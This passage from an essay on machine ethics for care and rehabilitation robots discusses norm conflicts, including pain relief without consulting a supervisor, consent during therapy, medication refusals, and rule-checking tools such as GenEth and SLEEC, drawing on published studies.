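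Scheutz concludes that robots need explicit representations of norms and must reason about them much as people do. He thinks a human carer's decision would depend on how bad the pain was, how much empathy the carer felt, how willing they were to ignore strict orders, and whether they could justify themselves to the supervisor afterwards. He admits that nobody yet knows what human moral competence consists of.

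Scheutz's argument shows that a robot needs some way to compare violations, not just a list of forbidden actions, but it does not show that the comparison has to resemble human reasoning. Engineers could instead give each option a number for how badly it breaks a norm. He answers that suitable numbers will probably not be available when the robot needs them. That is plausible for a sudden emergency, but a designer can foresee months in advance that a patient may be in pain while the network is down.

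### Whether better design removes the conflict

A standing order is a prescriber's advance permission to give a particular medicine under stated conditions. For this patient, it might allow the robot to give one tablet on request if the patient rates the pain at six or more out of ten, at least six hours have passed since the last tablet, and the patient has had fewer than four tablets in the past 24 hours. The order would act as a defeater of the rule that the robot must consult before giving any medicine, so the rule would not apply when the order covers the medicine. The robot could then give the tablet without breaking any rule, and report it when the connection returned.

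A locked dispenser could enforce the dose limit even if the robot miscounted. A second channel, such as a mobile phone link to a nurse on call, would make the robot less likely to be cut off. If each channel is down 1% of the time and they fail independently, the robot is cut off for about 53 minutes a year instead of 88 hours. A power cut could disable both at once, so the real figure would be worse. Carers would probably welcome such a link. Londoño, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots*, surveyed 298 caregivers in the United States, Mexico and Chile, who generally viewed care robots positively but raised concerns about dependability and the need for human oversight.

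Scheutz's case also depends on the robot knowing that the medicine is harmless. If the robot can reliably establish this, a prescriber can write the same test into the standing order. Otherwise, the consultation rule serves its purpose, and the robot should hesitate to break it.

Designers can therefore avoid this conflict by planning ahead, but some harder cases remain. The patient might have had the fourth tablet and still be in agony, or have a new pain that the order does not cover. The medicine might then do real harm, so the robot should probably not give it. It can still try moving the patient into a different position, keep calling, contact the emergency services and explain why it is waiting.

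Scheutz would reply, correctly, that no designer can foresee everything. But a robot in an unforeseen situation is also more likely to be wrong about the facts. Language models can reason about norms, but Bhamidipaty and colleagues found that they often misread their surroundings when they control a robot. This is a reason to use such reasoning as a fallback, for choosing among options that cannot do much damage, and to keep the dose limit outside the model's control.

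If a robot without a standing order were caring for Scheutz's patient, and the medicine really was harmless, the robot would be right to give it. The duty to consult the supervisor is a prima facie duty meant to protect the patient, and here it would protect nobody. The robot would still have to report promptly to the supervisor.

### Discomfort as part of the treatment

The pain of Scheutz's patient is unplanned, but a rehabilitation robot has to make patients work hard, and sometimes hurts them, because its designers expect this to benefit them later. The conflict between comfort and benefit is therefore part of the robot's control settings.

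One conflict is over how much a robot should help. A robot that moves a weak limb for the patient spares them effort, but people tend to rely too much on such help, which may hinder their recovery. *AR3n*, a study of a robot controller, calls this the guidance hypothesis and cites it as the reason for assist-as-needed controllers, which adjust their help to the patient's performance.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Intensive In-Bed Sensorimotor Rehabilitation of Early Subacute Stroke Survivors With Severe Hemiplegia*, used this approach in a wearable ankle robot for people who could not visibly move one ankle after a stroke. The patient plays a video game by moving the foot up and down, for example to fly a plane through gaps. If the foot does not reach the target, the robot waits two or three seconds while the patient tries, then completes the movement. A longer wait gives the patient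 more practice but demands more effort and may cause more frustration.

Another setting is when to stop. The same robot stretches stiff ankles, and its stopping rule uses two measurements: the ankle's angle θ and the torque M with which it resists. The therapist sets a torque limit Mp. The therapist also finds the end of the ankle's range, θp, by pushing the foot by hand, and the robot may go a little further, by θd. In one direction, the rule for the speed V is:

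- While M < Mp and θ < θp + θd, V = max(C/M, Vmin).
- When either limit is reached, V = 0 for about five seconds.
- After that, V = −Vmax, so the foot moves back at full speed.

C is a constant, so the robot slows as resistance grows, but never below the minimum speed Vmin. The pause lets the stretched tissue relax. As an invented example, let C = 60, Vmin = 5 degrees per second, Mp = 15 newton metres, θp = 10° and θd = 5°.

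| Angle | Resistance (newton metres) | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 3 | Stretches at 20° per second |
| 5° | 6 | Stretches at 10° per second |
| 10° | 14 | Stretches at 5° per second |
| 11° | 15 | Stops, holds for five seconds, then moves back |

This rule does not account for pain. A patient whose ankle starts to hurt at 8 newton metres gets the same stretch as one who feels no pain at 15, unless the therapist sets a lower limit.

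Other designs do take account of pain. *Design, control, and computational validation of a mechanically decoupled 3-DOF ankle rehabilitation* describes a device for which the therapist enters the patient's pain level as low, medium or high. The foot moves upward 20° at low pain, 13° at medium and 6° at high. The therapist can change the level only between sessions or during a pause, so the patient has to wait for someone else to act. A robot in *Hybrid Control Strategies for Safe and Adaptive Robot-Assisted Dressing* (2025) responds directly when the user reports pain. It pauses and then continues more slowly, or abandons the task if it cannot go any slower.

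An engineer could combine these ideas by lowering the ankle robot's torque limit by a fifth each time the patient says "that hurts". Three complaints would reduce the limit from 15 newton metres to 7.7. The session would hurt less, but it might also do less good. No formula can determine how much benefit to give up for how much comfort, so the patient should decide, with a therapist's advice.

### What consent changes

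Patients normally agree to therapy in advance. Whether this removes the violation or only justifies it depends on the norm.

One norm forbids moving another person's body without permission. Consent is a defeater for this norm, so stretching a patient who has agreed to it violates nothing that would need to be justified. Another norm forbids causing pain, and consent alone does not seem enough to set it aside. Most people would think that a therapist did wrong by hurting a willing patient with an exercise the therapist knew to be useless. The expected benefit justifies the pain, but the therapist still owes it to the patient to cause no more than the treatment requires.

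A patient accepts pain because somebody has said that it will help. If that is false, the consent rests on a mistake, even if competent adults can agree to pain for any reason they like. Marathon runners also agree to pain, but they usually know what they will get in return.

The ankle robot may stretch the ankle a few degrees past the limit that the therapist found by hand, to leave room for improvement. A patient who has agreed to be stretched "as far as your ankle goes" has not clearly consented to this, so the therapist should mention it.

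Patients can also change their minds halfway through. The robot then no longer has permission to continue, but stopping immediately may not be a good way to comply, because a patient halfway out of a chair could fall if the robot let go. The robot in *A Reactive Robotized Interface for Lower Limb Rehabilitation* (2015), which helps people stand up, instead returns to its starting position when it detects that the patient is abandoning the movement. In *Phase-II Clinical Validation of a Powered Exoskeleton*, a motorised elbow brace stops pushing and gives way to the patient's own movement if the torque passes a limit set for that patient.

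*Shoulder Range of Motion Rehabilitation Robot Incorporating Scapulohumeral Rhythm for Frozen Shoulder* (Cho, Hur and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that lifts and turns a stiff arm. Patients can press a button when they expect the discomfort to become too much. The robot then stops, but it holds the arm there for ten seconds, as part of the exercise, before bringing it back. This makes sense if the patient means "this is as far as I can go", but if the patient means "I want this to end", the robot continues the treatment for ten seconds without consent. A separate switch cuts power to the motors, though an arm in the air may then need support. Cho and colleagues tested the robot on one healthy man, so their trial could not show how patients in pain would use the button. Two buttons, one for "far enough" and one for "take my arm down now", would avoid the ambiguity.

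Some patients may ask in advance not to be allowed to give up. A robot can respect this request by encouraging them when they groan or complain. But one command should always end the exercise, because patients cannot know beforehand how much it will hurt.

### Whether the therapy works

The English standard for stroke care covers both benefit and comfort. Patients should get at least 45 minutes of each therapy they need, five days a week, for as long as they continue to benefit and can tolerate it. Rodgers, Bosomworth and colleagues (2019), in *Robot assisted training for the upper limb after stroke (RATULS)*, tested whether training with one kind of robot benefited patients. They recruited 770 people in the United Kingdom who had moderate or severe difficulty using an arm after a first stroke between a week and five years earlier.

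The researchers randomly assigned the patients to three groups. One trained with the MIT-Manus robotic gym, a set of machines for the shoulder, elbow, wrist and hand. Another received enhanced therapy, in which they practised everyday tasks with a therapist. Both groups had 45-minute sessions three times a week for twelve weeks, on top of usual care. The third group had usual care only. Success meant an improvement of three to six points on a 57-point test of arm function, depending on how severe the problem was at the start.

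| Treatment | Success at three months | Arm pain at three months (0 to 10) | Average cost over six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot training | 44% | 2.5 | £5,387 |
| Enhanced therapy | 50% | 2.2 | £4,451 |
| Usual care | 42% | 2.7 | £3,785 |

The differences in success and pain were small enough to be due to chance. Robot training improved patients' movement slightly more than usual care, but this did not help them use the arm or manage daily life better. The pain scores suggest the training did no lasting harm, though they do not measure how much the sessions hurt. Rodgers and colleagues concluded that their results did not support using this training in routine care.

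For patients like these, the promise of a more useful arm was therefore a poor reason to put up with as many as 36 sessions on the machine. People can be eager to consent to a treatment that turns out not to help them. Many of these patients had wanted the extra treatment, and most of those who left the usual-care group in the first three months did so because they were disappointed with their allocation.

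Newer evidence is more favourable to robots. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of robotic-assisted upper extremity therapy for stroke patients*, combined 42 randomised trials covering 1,678 patients and found that robot therapy improved movement and daily activities more than conventional therapy did. The gains were large enough to matter to patients in two groups: those between one and six months after a stroke, and those with severe impairment. For these patients, Wang and colleagues report an advantage of 8.8 points on a 66-point movement scale, compared with the robot group's 2.8-point advantage over usual care on that scale in RATULS.

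One reason for caution is that the trials averaged 40 patients each, and small trials tend to give less reliable results. In at least three of them, the robot group had robot sessions in addition to the conventional therapy that both groups received, so some of the benefit may have come from extra practice. Wang and colleagues also excluded trials that mixed patients at different stages of recovery without analysing them separately, and they do not list RATULS among the arm-robot trials. Their results are reasonable evidence for offering robot therapy in the first months after a stroke, but weaker evidence for offering it to patients whose stroke was years ago.

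These comparisons do not show whether patients benefit from the robot's physical help or only from the practice that comes with it. Choudhuri, Solomon and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of robotic assistance on upper-limb sensorimotor recovery*, looked for trials in which both groups did similar exercises on a robot but received different amounts or kinds of help. In one, some patients got enough help to succeed in 82% of attempts and others only enough for 55%. Nine trials with 272 stroke survivors had comparable data. The combined effect favoured the experimental groups by 0.43 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.86, so the true benefit could be anything from nothing to large. Choudhuri and colleagues rate the certainty of this evidence as low. A designer who makes patients struggle for an extra three seconds therefore has little evidence that doing so will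 improve their recovery.

There is also little evidence about the strong stretching, which is the most uncomfortable part. Zhang and colleagues compared nine patients who had it with nine who had gentle movement in the middle of the ankle's range. The first group recovered more strength and movement, and the robot harmed nobody. But that group also had help from the robot and live feedback on a screen, so the trial cannot show that the stretching caused the greater recovery.

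In RATULS, patients trained face to face with a therapist. *Telerehabilitation robotics for upper limb rehabilitation after stroke (TRUST)* (Shankar, Choo and colleagues, 2026) sets out the plan for a trial of arm robots in telerehabilitation, in which therapists work with patients remotely. If the connection failed during a session, a patient in pain would have nobody to consult, much like Scheutz's patient. The robot's stop command should therefore work without a network.

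### How hard a robot may urge

Patients can benefit from therapy only if they attend it. Zhong and Schmiedel (2025), in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, studied plans for a robot that would remind nursing-home residents of therapy appointments and walk them there. They held interviews and two group discussions at a home in Switzerland with 23 people: five residents, eight caregivers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders. In the interviews, participants said what mattered to them at each step of the robot's task and chose the three most important values from a set of 14 cards.

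The main disagreement was about what should happen when a resident says no. Caregivers, therapists, relatives and bystanders all wanted the robot to encourage the resident before accepting the refusal. One relative said the robot "should motivate but not decide". A therapist said that staff always try at least twice, and that the skill lies in recognising whether a resident is still undecided or will not change their mind. The therapist doubted that a robot could do this. All the groups agreed that the resident's decision should be final. Caregivers and therapists also wanted the robot to tell them about a refusal so that they could step in.

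Residents, the people the robot would be encouraging, were the only group that did not ask for this encouragement. The study included only five of them, all in one home, so it cannot show what residents in general want. No survey of opinions can settle how much pressure is right. But engineers can build the study's compromise: the robot gives a reminder, explains the benefit of the session, asks once more, and then accepts the answer. A fixed limit on the number of attempts would partly make up for the robot's lack of tact, since a machine that never tires could otherwise wear a resident down.

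Telling staff about the refusal also has a drawback. Zhong and Schmiedel warn that residents may feel watched if the robot passes on information about their health, and suggest that it ask for permission first. A robot could report "she is not coming today" and let the resident explain why. It is harder to decide what a robot should do when somebody refuses medicine, which may be more dangerous.

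In *“I’ll take care of you,” said the robot*, Fosch-Villaronga and Albo-Canals (2019) reviewed the rules for therapy robots. They found no practical guidelines for using robots in therapy. The one safety standard for personal care robots dealt with physical hazards and set no limits on emotional pressure.

A robot persuades honestly when it gives patients true reasons and leaves the decision to them. A white lie, such as "this won't hurt" or "just one more" when five remain, may get a patient through a session. But it undermines the consent that made the session acceptable, because the patient is agreeing to something other than what will happen. Patients who notice the lie may also stop believing the robot when it says an exercise is safe.

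A therapy robot can deceive patients without saying anything. Zhang and colleagues note that patients who were trying hard to reach a target in the game might not notice that the robot was helping, and that this kept them engaged. One of the trials that Choudhuri and colleagues reviewed gave half its patients no physical help but made their movements look bigger on the screen. Both methods can encourage people who would otherwise give up, but they can also give patients a false idea of how well they are recovering. A therapist can prevent most of this misunderstanding by explaining at the start that the robot will sometimes help without announcing it, and by showing patients their unassisted results at the end.

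## Care robots when a user's wishes conflict with preventing harm

A nursing-home resident who skips one therapy session loses little, and the robot can try again the next day. Refusing medicine can be more serious. If a patient refuses her evening dose and the care robot accepts her answer, her health may suffer. But if the robot tells her doctor or gives her the medicine anyway, it interferes with a decision about her own body. The duty to respect her autonomy, her right to run her own life, conflicts with the duty to prevent harm.

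*Building a Companion* (Berlinger et al., 2026) describes ElliQ, a companion robot that can already keep track of a user's medicines and notify a caregiver if the user is not feeling well. ElliQ cannot force anyone to swallow a tablet, but the designers of such a robot still have to decide when it should report a refusal even if the user objects.

Researchers have tried to settle this conflict by having a program learn a principle from cases ethicists have decided, and by having people decide in advance and write the answer into the robot's rules.

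### Learning a principle from decided cases

The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson pioneered the use of decided cases in the 2000s. Anderson et al.'s *MedEthEx* presented a program that advised health workers on ethical dilemmas. Its prima facie duties came from the principles of the bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, which include respecting autonomy, doing good and avoiding harm. The program learned from cases which duty should prevail when duties conflict.

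The Andersons later gave a learned principle to Nao, a toddler-sized robot. According to UConn Today, the principle determined how often the robot reminded people to take their medicine and when it notified an overseer, such as a doctor. The Andersons acknowledged in Scientific American that the robot could choose among only a few options.

Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, extended the method to other kinds of dilemma. An ethicist takes the program through a series of cases:

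1. The ethicist names two possible actions and the duties that they affect.
2. Each action receives a whole number for each duty, positive if it satisfies the duty and negative if it violates it. The scale can start at −1 to 1 and widen when a case requires it.
3. The ethicist says which action is better. The program subtracts the worse action's scores from the better one's.
4. The program searches for the least restrictive set of thresholds that agrees with every decision so far.

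For example, suppose a patient refuses a vitamin, and the robot can either accept her refusal or notify her doctor. Using invented scores, accepting gets 1 for autonomy, −1 for doing good and 0 for preventing harm, while notifying gets −1, 1 and 0. If she refuses her heart medicine instead, the scores for autonomy and doing good stay the same, but accepting gets −1 for preventing harm and notifying gets 1. The table gives the score for notifying minus the score for accepting.

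| Refused medicine | Autonomy | Doing good | Preventing harm | Ethicists' decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vitamin | −2 | 2 | 0 | Accept the refusal |
| Heart medicine | −2 | 2 | 2 | Notify the doctor |

Let ΔH be how much better action X scores than action Y on preventing harm, and ΔA how much better it scores on autonomy. One principle that agrees with both decisions is that X is preferable to Y if

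ΔH ≥ 1, or (ΔH ≥ −1 and ΔA ≥ −1)

For the heart medicine, notifying passes the first test because ΔH = 2. For the vitamin, accepting passes the second test because ΔH = 0 and ΔA = 2.

Now suppose the patient refuses a tablet for swollen ankles, and notifying scores only 1 point better on preventing harm. Notifying passes the first test, but accepting the refusal passes the second, with ΔH = −1 and ΔA = 2. Each action counts as preferable to the other, which GenEth treats as a tie. The ethicists have not yet decided a case like this. If they say that the robot should accept the refusal, the first threshold rises to ΔH ≥ 2 and the tie disappears.

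If ethicists decide two cases with identical scores differently, the program detects the contradiction. Either one decision is wrong, a relevant duty is missing from the list, or the scale is too coarse to show a difference of degree. Anderson and Anderson say they have proved that a simple weighted sum of the scores could not replace the thresholds, because it cannot capture the relationships between the duties in their cases.

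The published principles look much like this one. GenEth used six cases about when a car should take control from its driver to learn a principle with five alternative conditions. Under one condition, the action that keeps better to the speed limit is preferable, provided that it is not much worse at preventing imminent harm to people. A driver may therefore speed to get a passenger to hospital.

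Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2017), in *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, applied the approach to a robot for elderly people that scores all its possible actions, not just two. These are its scores for three of them at one moment, leaving out duties on which all three score 0:

| Action | Honour commitments | Stay ready for use | Do good | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remind | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
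| Warn | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |

The principle selected the reminder, the only one of the three actions that keeps a commitment. The reminder also does not infringe the patient's autonomy, whereas notifying someone else infringes it most. All three actions scored 0 on preventing harm. If missing a dose put the patient in danger, those scores would change and notifying someone might become preferable.

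### The test against ethicists

Anderson and Anderson tested GenEth's principles with 28 multiple-choice questions on reminding patients about medicine, reconsidering a refusal of treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Five ethicists answered them, and 123 of their 140 answers (88%) matched the system's. On every question, most of the ethicists chose the same answer as the system.

This result is weaker than it looks because about 60% of the questions came from cases the program had learned from, and one of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the program every time. The other four agreed with it on 95 of 112 answers (85%), and the one who disagreed most did so on a quarter of the questions.

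The ethicists disagreed most about whether a health worker should try again to change a patient's mind or accept the refusal as final. Anderson and Anderson respond that a robot is less likely to work in such a sensitive area, and that machines should not make decisions that ethicists disagree about. This restriction is sensible, but it leaves the robot without guidance for some patients who refuse.

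The method does let an engineer explain a decision by tracing it to the threshold it passed, and then to the cases behind that threshold. A daughter who asks why the robot called the doctor could learn that her mother's case resembled the heart patient's. But the explanation is only as good as the scores. If the robot wrongly scores a missed dose as harmless, it will accept the refusal even though its principle is sound.

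### Deciding for the robot in advance

*Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction* (Townsend, Parnell and colleagues, 2025) leaves the moral choice to people. When a user refuses medicine, doctors, nurses, carers and patients decide what should happen, and the robot carries out their decision. To avoid favouring themselves, the people deciding imagine that they do not know which person in the situation they will be, which the philosopher John Rawls called the veil of ignorance.

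To organise the decision, Townsend and colleagues use a decision ladder. This is a diagram that climbs from a signal to a choice of goal and then descends to an action. For a user who refuses medicine, the steps are roughly these:

1. A timer goes off and the robot tells the user that the medicine is due.
2. The user refuses. The robot checks whether the medicine is critical to the user's health and how urgent it is.
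3. At the top of the ladder, somebody predicts the consequences of each option and chooses between preventing harm and respecting autonomy.
4. The chosen goal determines a target, such as "the user has had the medicine", and the tasks that lead to it.
5. The robot performs the tasks.

Townsend and colleagues think that a robot can manage the lower steps but not the third, which requires an understanding of the wider situation. People therefore take that step beforehand. The ladder then has four ways down, each with its own rule:

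| Medicine | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Critical, high urgency | Asthma inhaler | 1. Give the medicine and call support immediately. |
| Critical, moderate or low urgency | Antibiotic | 2. Stand off for two hours before giving the medicine and calling support. |
| Not critical | Vitamin | 3. Do not give the medicine, and count consecutive refusals. |
| Not critical, ten refusals | Vitamin | 4. Call support and reset the counter. |

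Each pair can become one rule of the form "when A then B unless C", where the second rule supplies C, the defeater. For example, rules 3 and 4 combine into "when the user refuses non-critical medicine, record the refusal, unless there have already been ten refusals, in which case call support". The robot provisionally concludes B when A holds, and withdraws that conclusion if it detects C. Logicians call this non-monotonic reasoning, because new information can remove a conclusion as well as add one.

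Translating such rules into code can change them. As worded, Rule 2 covers moderate urgency, but in the code its defeater applies only when urgency is below medium. A robot running the code would therefore treat a moderately urgent medicine as an emergency and give it within a minute. The waiting time also changes, from waiting two hours before acting in the written rule to acting at any time within two hours in the code. The code is closer to the ladder, where the user must have the medicine by the end of that period, because a robot following the written rule would only start acting then.

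Rule 1 has a more serious problem. *Bioethics Legal and Clinical Case Studies*, a textbook, notes that competent patients in the United States have a legal right to refuse most treatment, even for frivolous reasons. That right still applies when the medicine is critical. The rule also does not specify how a robot should give medicine to somebody who will not take it. A safer version would require the robot to stay with the patient, keep the medicine within reach and immediately call support, so that a nurse or doctor can find out whether the patient understands what she is refusing.

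Townsend and colleagues use their rules to illustrate the method and do not claim that the rules are morally correct. They say that the next step is to interview the people concerned. They also admit that they cannot guarantee a complete list of defeaters, though people can add more as needed.

They also don't offer a fixed ranking of the rules. "Do no harm" should not always come before "respect autonomy", because sometimes the harm is trivial and the interference grave, as when a patient is held down to give her a vitamin. They leave open whether the rules should start out equal or in some default order. Without a fixed ranking, the rules are more sensitive to circumstances than Asimov's, but somebody has to work out the priorities again for each new situation.

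Written rules are easier for a nurse or a patient's family to check than a table of scores. But they cover only the situations their writers thought of, while a learned principle gives some answer whenever the robot can score its options. That answer may be wrong, so when no written rule applies, a robot should probably call someone instead of relying on the learned principle.

### The robot and the curtains

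Townsend and colleagues write their rules in a language designed for SLEEC rules, which cover social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) explains that such rules specify how a robot should respond to particular conditions while it pursues its overall goals, but do not set those goals.

The best-known example involves a robot that helps a user in a nursing home. When the user tells it to open the curtains, it should open them, unless she is undressed, in which case it should leave them closed and tell her why. A second defeater says that if she is highly distressed, it should open them after all. If both defeaters apply, the later one takes priority:

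| User's state | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| Dressed | Opens the curtains |
| Undressed, not highly distressed | Leaves them closed and explains |
| Undressed, highly distressed | Opens the curtains |

The first defeater protects the user's privacy by overriding what she asked for. The second restores her choice when refusing might harm her.

Townsend and colleagues chose the word "unless" on the advice of lawyers, ethicists and others, who found it easier to read, but it can be ambiguous. Assadi and Inverardi (2026), in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, point out that earlier formal versions of the rule followed the philosopher W. V. Quine in reading "unless" as an "or" that allows both parts to be true. On that reading, "open the curtains unless the user is undressed" is satisfied even if the robot opens them while she is undressed, so the rule does not protect her privacy. They rewrite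 the rule as a chain of "if", "then" and "else".

Planning ahead can avoid some conflicts between a user's wish for open curtains and their privacy. Net curtains let in light without letting neighbours see in, and a dressing gown by the bed would often solve the problem. Before adding exceptions to a robot's rule, a designer might check whether a change to the room, such as fitting a blind, would make them unnecessary.

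### Finding conflicts before the robot is in use

When there are many rules, people may miss a conflict between them. Programs called satisfiability solvers can help by checking whether a set of logical statements can all be true at once. If they can't, the statements conflict.

Here is a small set of invented rules for a robot whose user cannot dress herself:

1. When the user asks for the curtains to be open, open them within ten minutes.
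2. Open the curtains only if the user is dressed.
3. If the user refuses to let the robot dress her, do not dress her.

Let A mean that she asks, O that the robot opens the curtains in time, D that she is dressed by then, and R that she refuses. The rules become:

A → O, O → D, R → ¬D

One morning the user is undressed, asks for the curtains to be open and refuses her clothes. The robot's rules require it to open the curtains when she asks, to have her dressed whenever they are open, and to leave her undressed if she refuses her clothes. It cannot follow all three rules, so it has to break one.

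Any two of the rules are compatible even on that morning:

| Rules in force | What the robot can do |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Dress her, then open the curtains |
| 1 and 3 | Open the curtains while she is undressed |
| 2 and 3 | Leave the curtains closed |
| 1, 2 and 3 | Nothing that obeys them all |

A check that only compares pairs of rules would therefore miss the conflict. So would a check for consistency in Ruth Barcan Marcus's sense, because the robot can obey all three rules on any day when the user asks for nothing. A useful check has to search for situations in which the robot cannot obey all the rules. There may be many situations to search, since twenty yes-or-no conditions can combine in 1,048,576 ways, but solvers can usually rule out large groups of combinations without trying each one.

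Researchers have built tools that do this for SLEEC rules. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026) describes two, using an assistive robot called ALMI as the example. One compares rules in pairs, and the other translates the whole set into logic and checks for problems that arise from several rules together. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) presents a version of the second tool that also flags redundant rules, rules that forbid too much and sets of rules that fail to prevent some undesirable behaviour. The tool reports problems in a form that lawyers, carers and engineers should all be able to follow.

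*Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes one such conflict, which *LEGOS-SLEEC* found in a system that monitors patients' vital signs. One rule required the system to continue tracking a patient's vital signs outdoors once it had started. Another prohibited outdoor tracking of vital signs once a new consent setting allowing only partial tracking was in force. Each rule is reasonable, but if the new setting had taken effect while the patient was out for a walk, the system would have broken one of them whether it kept tracking or stopped, and the software controlling it would have got stuck.

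The tool identified the two rules and the situation in which they clashed, but could not determine which should take priority. The patient's consent should normally prevail, since the monitoring is for the patient's benefit. If stopping suddenly would be dangerous, the system could first warn the patient. The choice is harder for the three curtain rules. A defeater in Rule 1 would leave the user in a dark room, one in Rule 2 would expose her to the neighbours, and one in Rule 3 would let a machine dress her against her will. The last seems clearly the worst, and the user should probably choose between the other two.

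### Grading "highly distressed"

A solver treats "highly distressed" as either true or false, but distress comes in degrees. Assadi and Inverardi propose using fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true, with a value between 0 and 1.

They use a similar method to determine whether the user is dressed. She gives each type of clothing a value and sets a threshold, 0.8 in their example. A shirt counts for 0.4 and trousers for 0.5, so wearing both meets the threshold. A hat and one sock total only 0.23, so the robot concludes she is undressed.

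For distress, the robot uses the user's age, blood pressure, body temperature and heart rate. It calculates how well each reading fits a category such as "high". A list of rules then links combinations of categories to low, medium or high distress, with typical values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Each rule receives a weight w, which is the lowest of its four degrees of fit. If a user's readings fit the categories in a rule to degrees of 0.9, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.4, its weight is 0.4. The overall distress score is the weighted average:

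D* = Σ(Dᵢ × wᵢ) / Σwᵢ

Dᵢ is the typical value for rule i. If the user is undressed, the robot opens the curtains only when D* is above 0.6. In Assadi and Inverardi's example, D* is 0.635, so the robot opens the curtains.

That result depends on where they put the threshold. They chose 0.6 because they consider high distress dominant above it. But if only medium and high rules apply, their formula gives 0.635 even when the medium rules carry more of the weight, 55% to 45%. The midpoint between the typical values for medium and high is 0.65, and with that threshold the same user's curtains would stay closed. Fuzzy logic handles the vague word better, but the robot still has to either open the curtains or leave them closed, so somebody has to choose a threshold.

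The measurements are also doubtful signs of distress. A fever raises body temperature whether or not someone is upset. In the example for a 40-year-old, a heart rate counts as fully high only above 180 beats a minute, which few people reach by being upset in bed. The proposal includes a worked example but no trial, so nobody knows how often the robot would be right. It would be better for the robot to ask the user how she feels first, and to rely on the measurements only when a user cannot answer.

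### How people judge forced medication

Rules like these depend on what people think a robot may do to a patient who refuses. Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues studied this with interviews and experiments in *Moral psychology of nursing robots*. In their story, set in 2035, a doctor tells a nurse to make sure a patient takes a medicine that would help but is not absolutely necessary. The patient refuses. The nurse, who is either a human or a robot, then either forces the patient to take it or disobeys the doctor.

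The team first read the version in which a robot uses force to 30 residents of nine care homes in Finland, whose average age was 80. Most reacted with aversion or fear. Many were so troubled by the patient's loss of autonomy that they forgot the nurse was a robot. The residents disagreed about whether a human nurse would be worse. Some thought so, because a human would know what they were doing. Others said one could at least ask a human for reasons or check what the doctor had meant. Two thirds held the doctor or the programmer responsible for what the robot did.

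In the experiments, participants rated the nurse's decision on a scale from 1 to 7, on which higher scores meant greater approval. When the nurse respected the refusal, the robot and the human received similar ratings. When the nurse used force, the robot did worse:

| Participants | Version of the story | Robot's rating compared with the human's |
|---|---|---|
| 135 library visitors | Original | 0.97 lower |
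| 981 people online | Nurse is good at the job | 0.58 lower |
| 981 people online | Nurse makes constant mistakes | 0.68 lower |
| 267 library visitors | Patient's health is unchanged the next day | 0.56 lower |
| 267 library visitors | Patient dies the next day of a sudden illness | 0.70 lower |

A final online experiment with 500 people varied whether the doctor was a human or an AI system. Participants again judged the robot nurse less favorably than the human nurse only when it used force, whether the order came from a human or an AI doctor. Approval was highest for a robot nurse that disobeyed an AI doctor.

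Four experiments found the same pattern, which is good evidence that people object more to force from a robot than from a human. But whether force is used matters more to them than who uses it. In the last experiment, the nurse's use of force accounted for about 17% of the variation in ratings, and the extra drop in ratings when a robot used force accounted for about 6%. Giving the job to a human would therefore not be enough to make forced medication acceptable.

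Because the medicine in the story was not essential, the findings support Townsend and colleagues' third rule, that the robot should not give a non-critical medicine to someone who refuses it. They provide much less evidence about the first rule, on critical medicine. Laakasuo and colleagues mention an earlier study by Dieter Vanderelst and Jurgen Willems in which people's views depended on the patient's condition and on whether the robot repeated its request or used force. The findings also come from people judging a short story, and a patient whose arm a robot has just gripped, or a daughter whose father died after refusing his tablets, might judge differently.

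When the story described a human nurse as incompetent, people preferred her to follow the doctor's order and use force. When it described her as competent, they preferred her to disobey. They seemed to think that a nurse must be competent to depart from instructions. They did not apply this standard to robots, and preferred that even an incompetent robot leave the patient alone. A manufacturer that doubts its robot's judgement therefore has a reason to make it more cautious about force rather than more obedient to the doctor.

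### What checking in advance can and cannot remove

Checking can remove contradictions between written rules, and it is much easier to change a rule in advance than to deal with the conflict while a patient waits. But a check covers only norms that somebody has written down. Townsend and colleagues' four rules would probably pass, because they apply to different kinds of medicine or different numbers of refusals, even though the first conflicts with the right to refuse treatment. If a lawyer added the rule "never give medicine to a competent patient who refuses it", a solver could find the conflict immediately, but it could not have supplied the rule itself.

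A logical check of the robot's rules does not show that its information is right. The robot may list a potassium tablet as a supplement when the tablet is vital to a patient whose other medicines lower her potassium. It would then follow its rule and count ten refusals while she became ill. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023), which shows how to turn such rules into exact logic, says that a full ethical review of the whole system remains essential.

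Changing a robot's rules so that they no longer conflict does not remove the conflict from the situation. Suppose the robot's rule on refusals does not apply in emergencies, and the robot calls a nurse, who gives a confused patient her insulin against her will. No written rule is broken, but the patient has still had an injection she did not want, and on W. D. Ross's view the duty to respect her wishes still counted. Even if the injection was justified, somebody should record what happened, explain it to her once she can understand, and tell her how to complain.

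When anyone gives the user medicine against her wishes, a contrary-to-duty rule could require the robot to notify the supervisor and arrange for someone to talk to the user within a day. Designers could check this rule along with the others, for instance to make sure a privacy setting does not block the notification.

Talking to the patient before she refuses anything could prevent some of these situations. She may dislike a tablet because it is hard to swallow or makes her dizzy, and a doctor may be able to prescribe something else. She can also say what she would want the robot to do if she became confused and refused her insulin, such as calling her sister first. But she may later refuse while thinking clearly and say she has changed her mind. The robot would then have two conflicting instructions from her, and a human should find out which one she means.

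## A cleaning robot that weighs four norms

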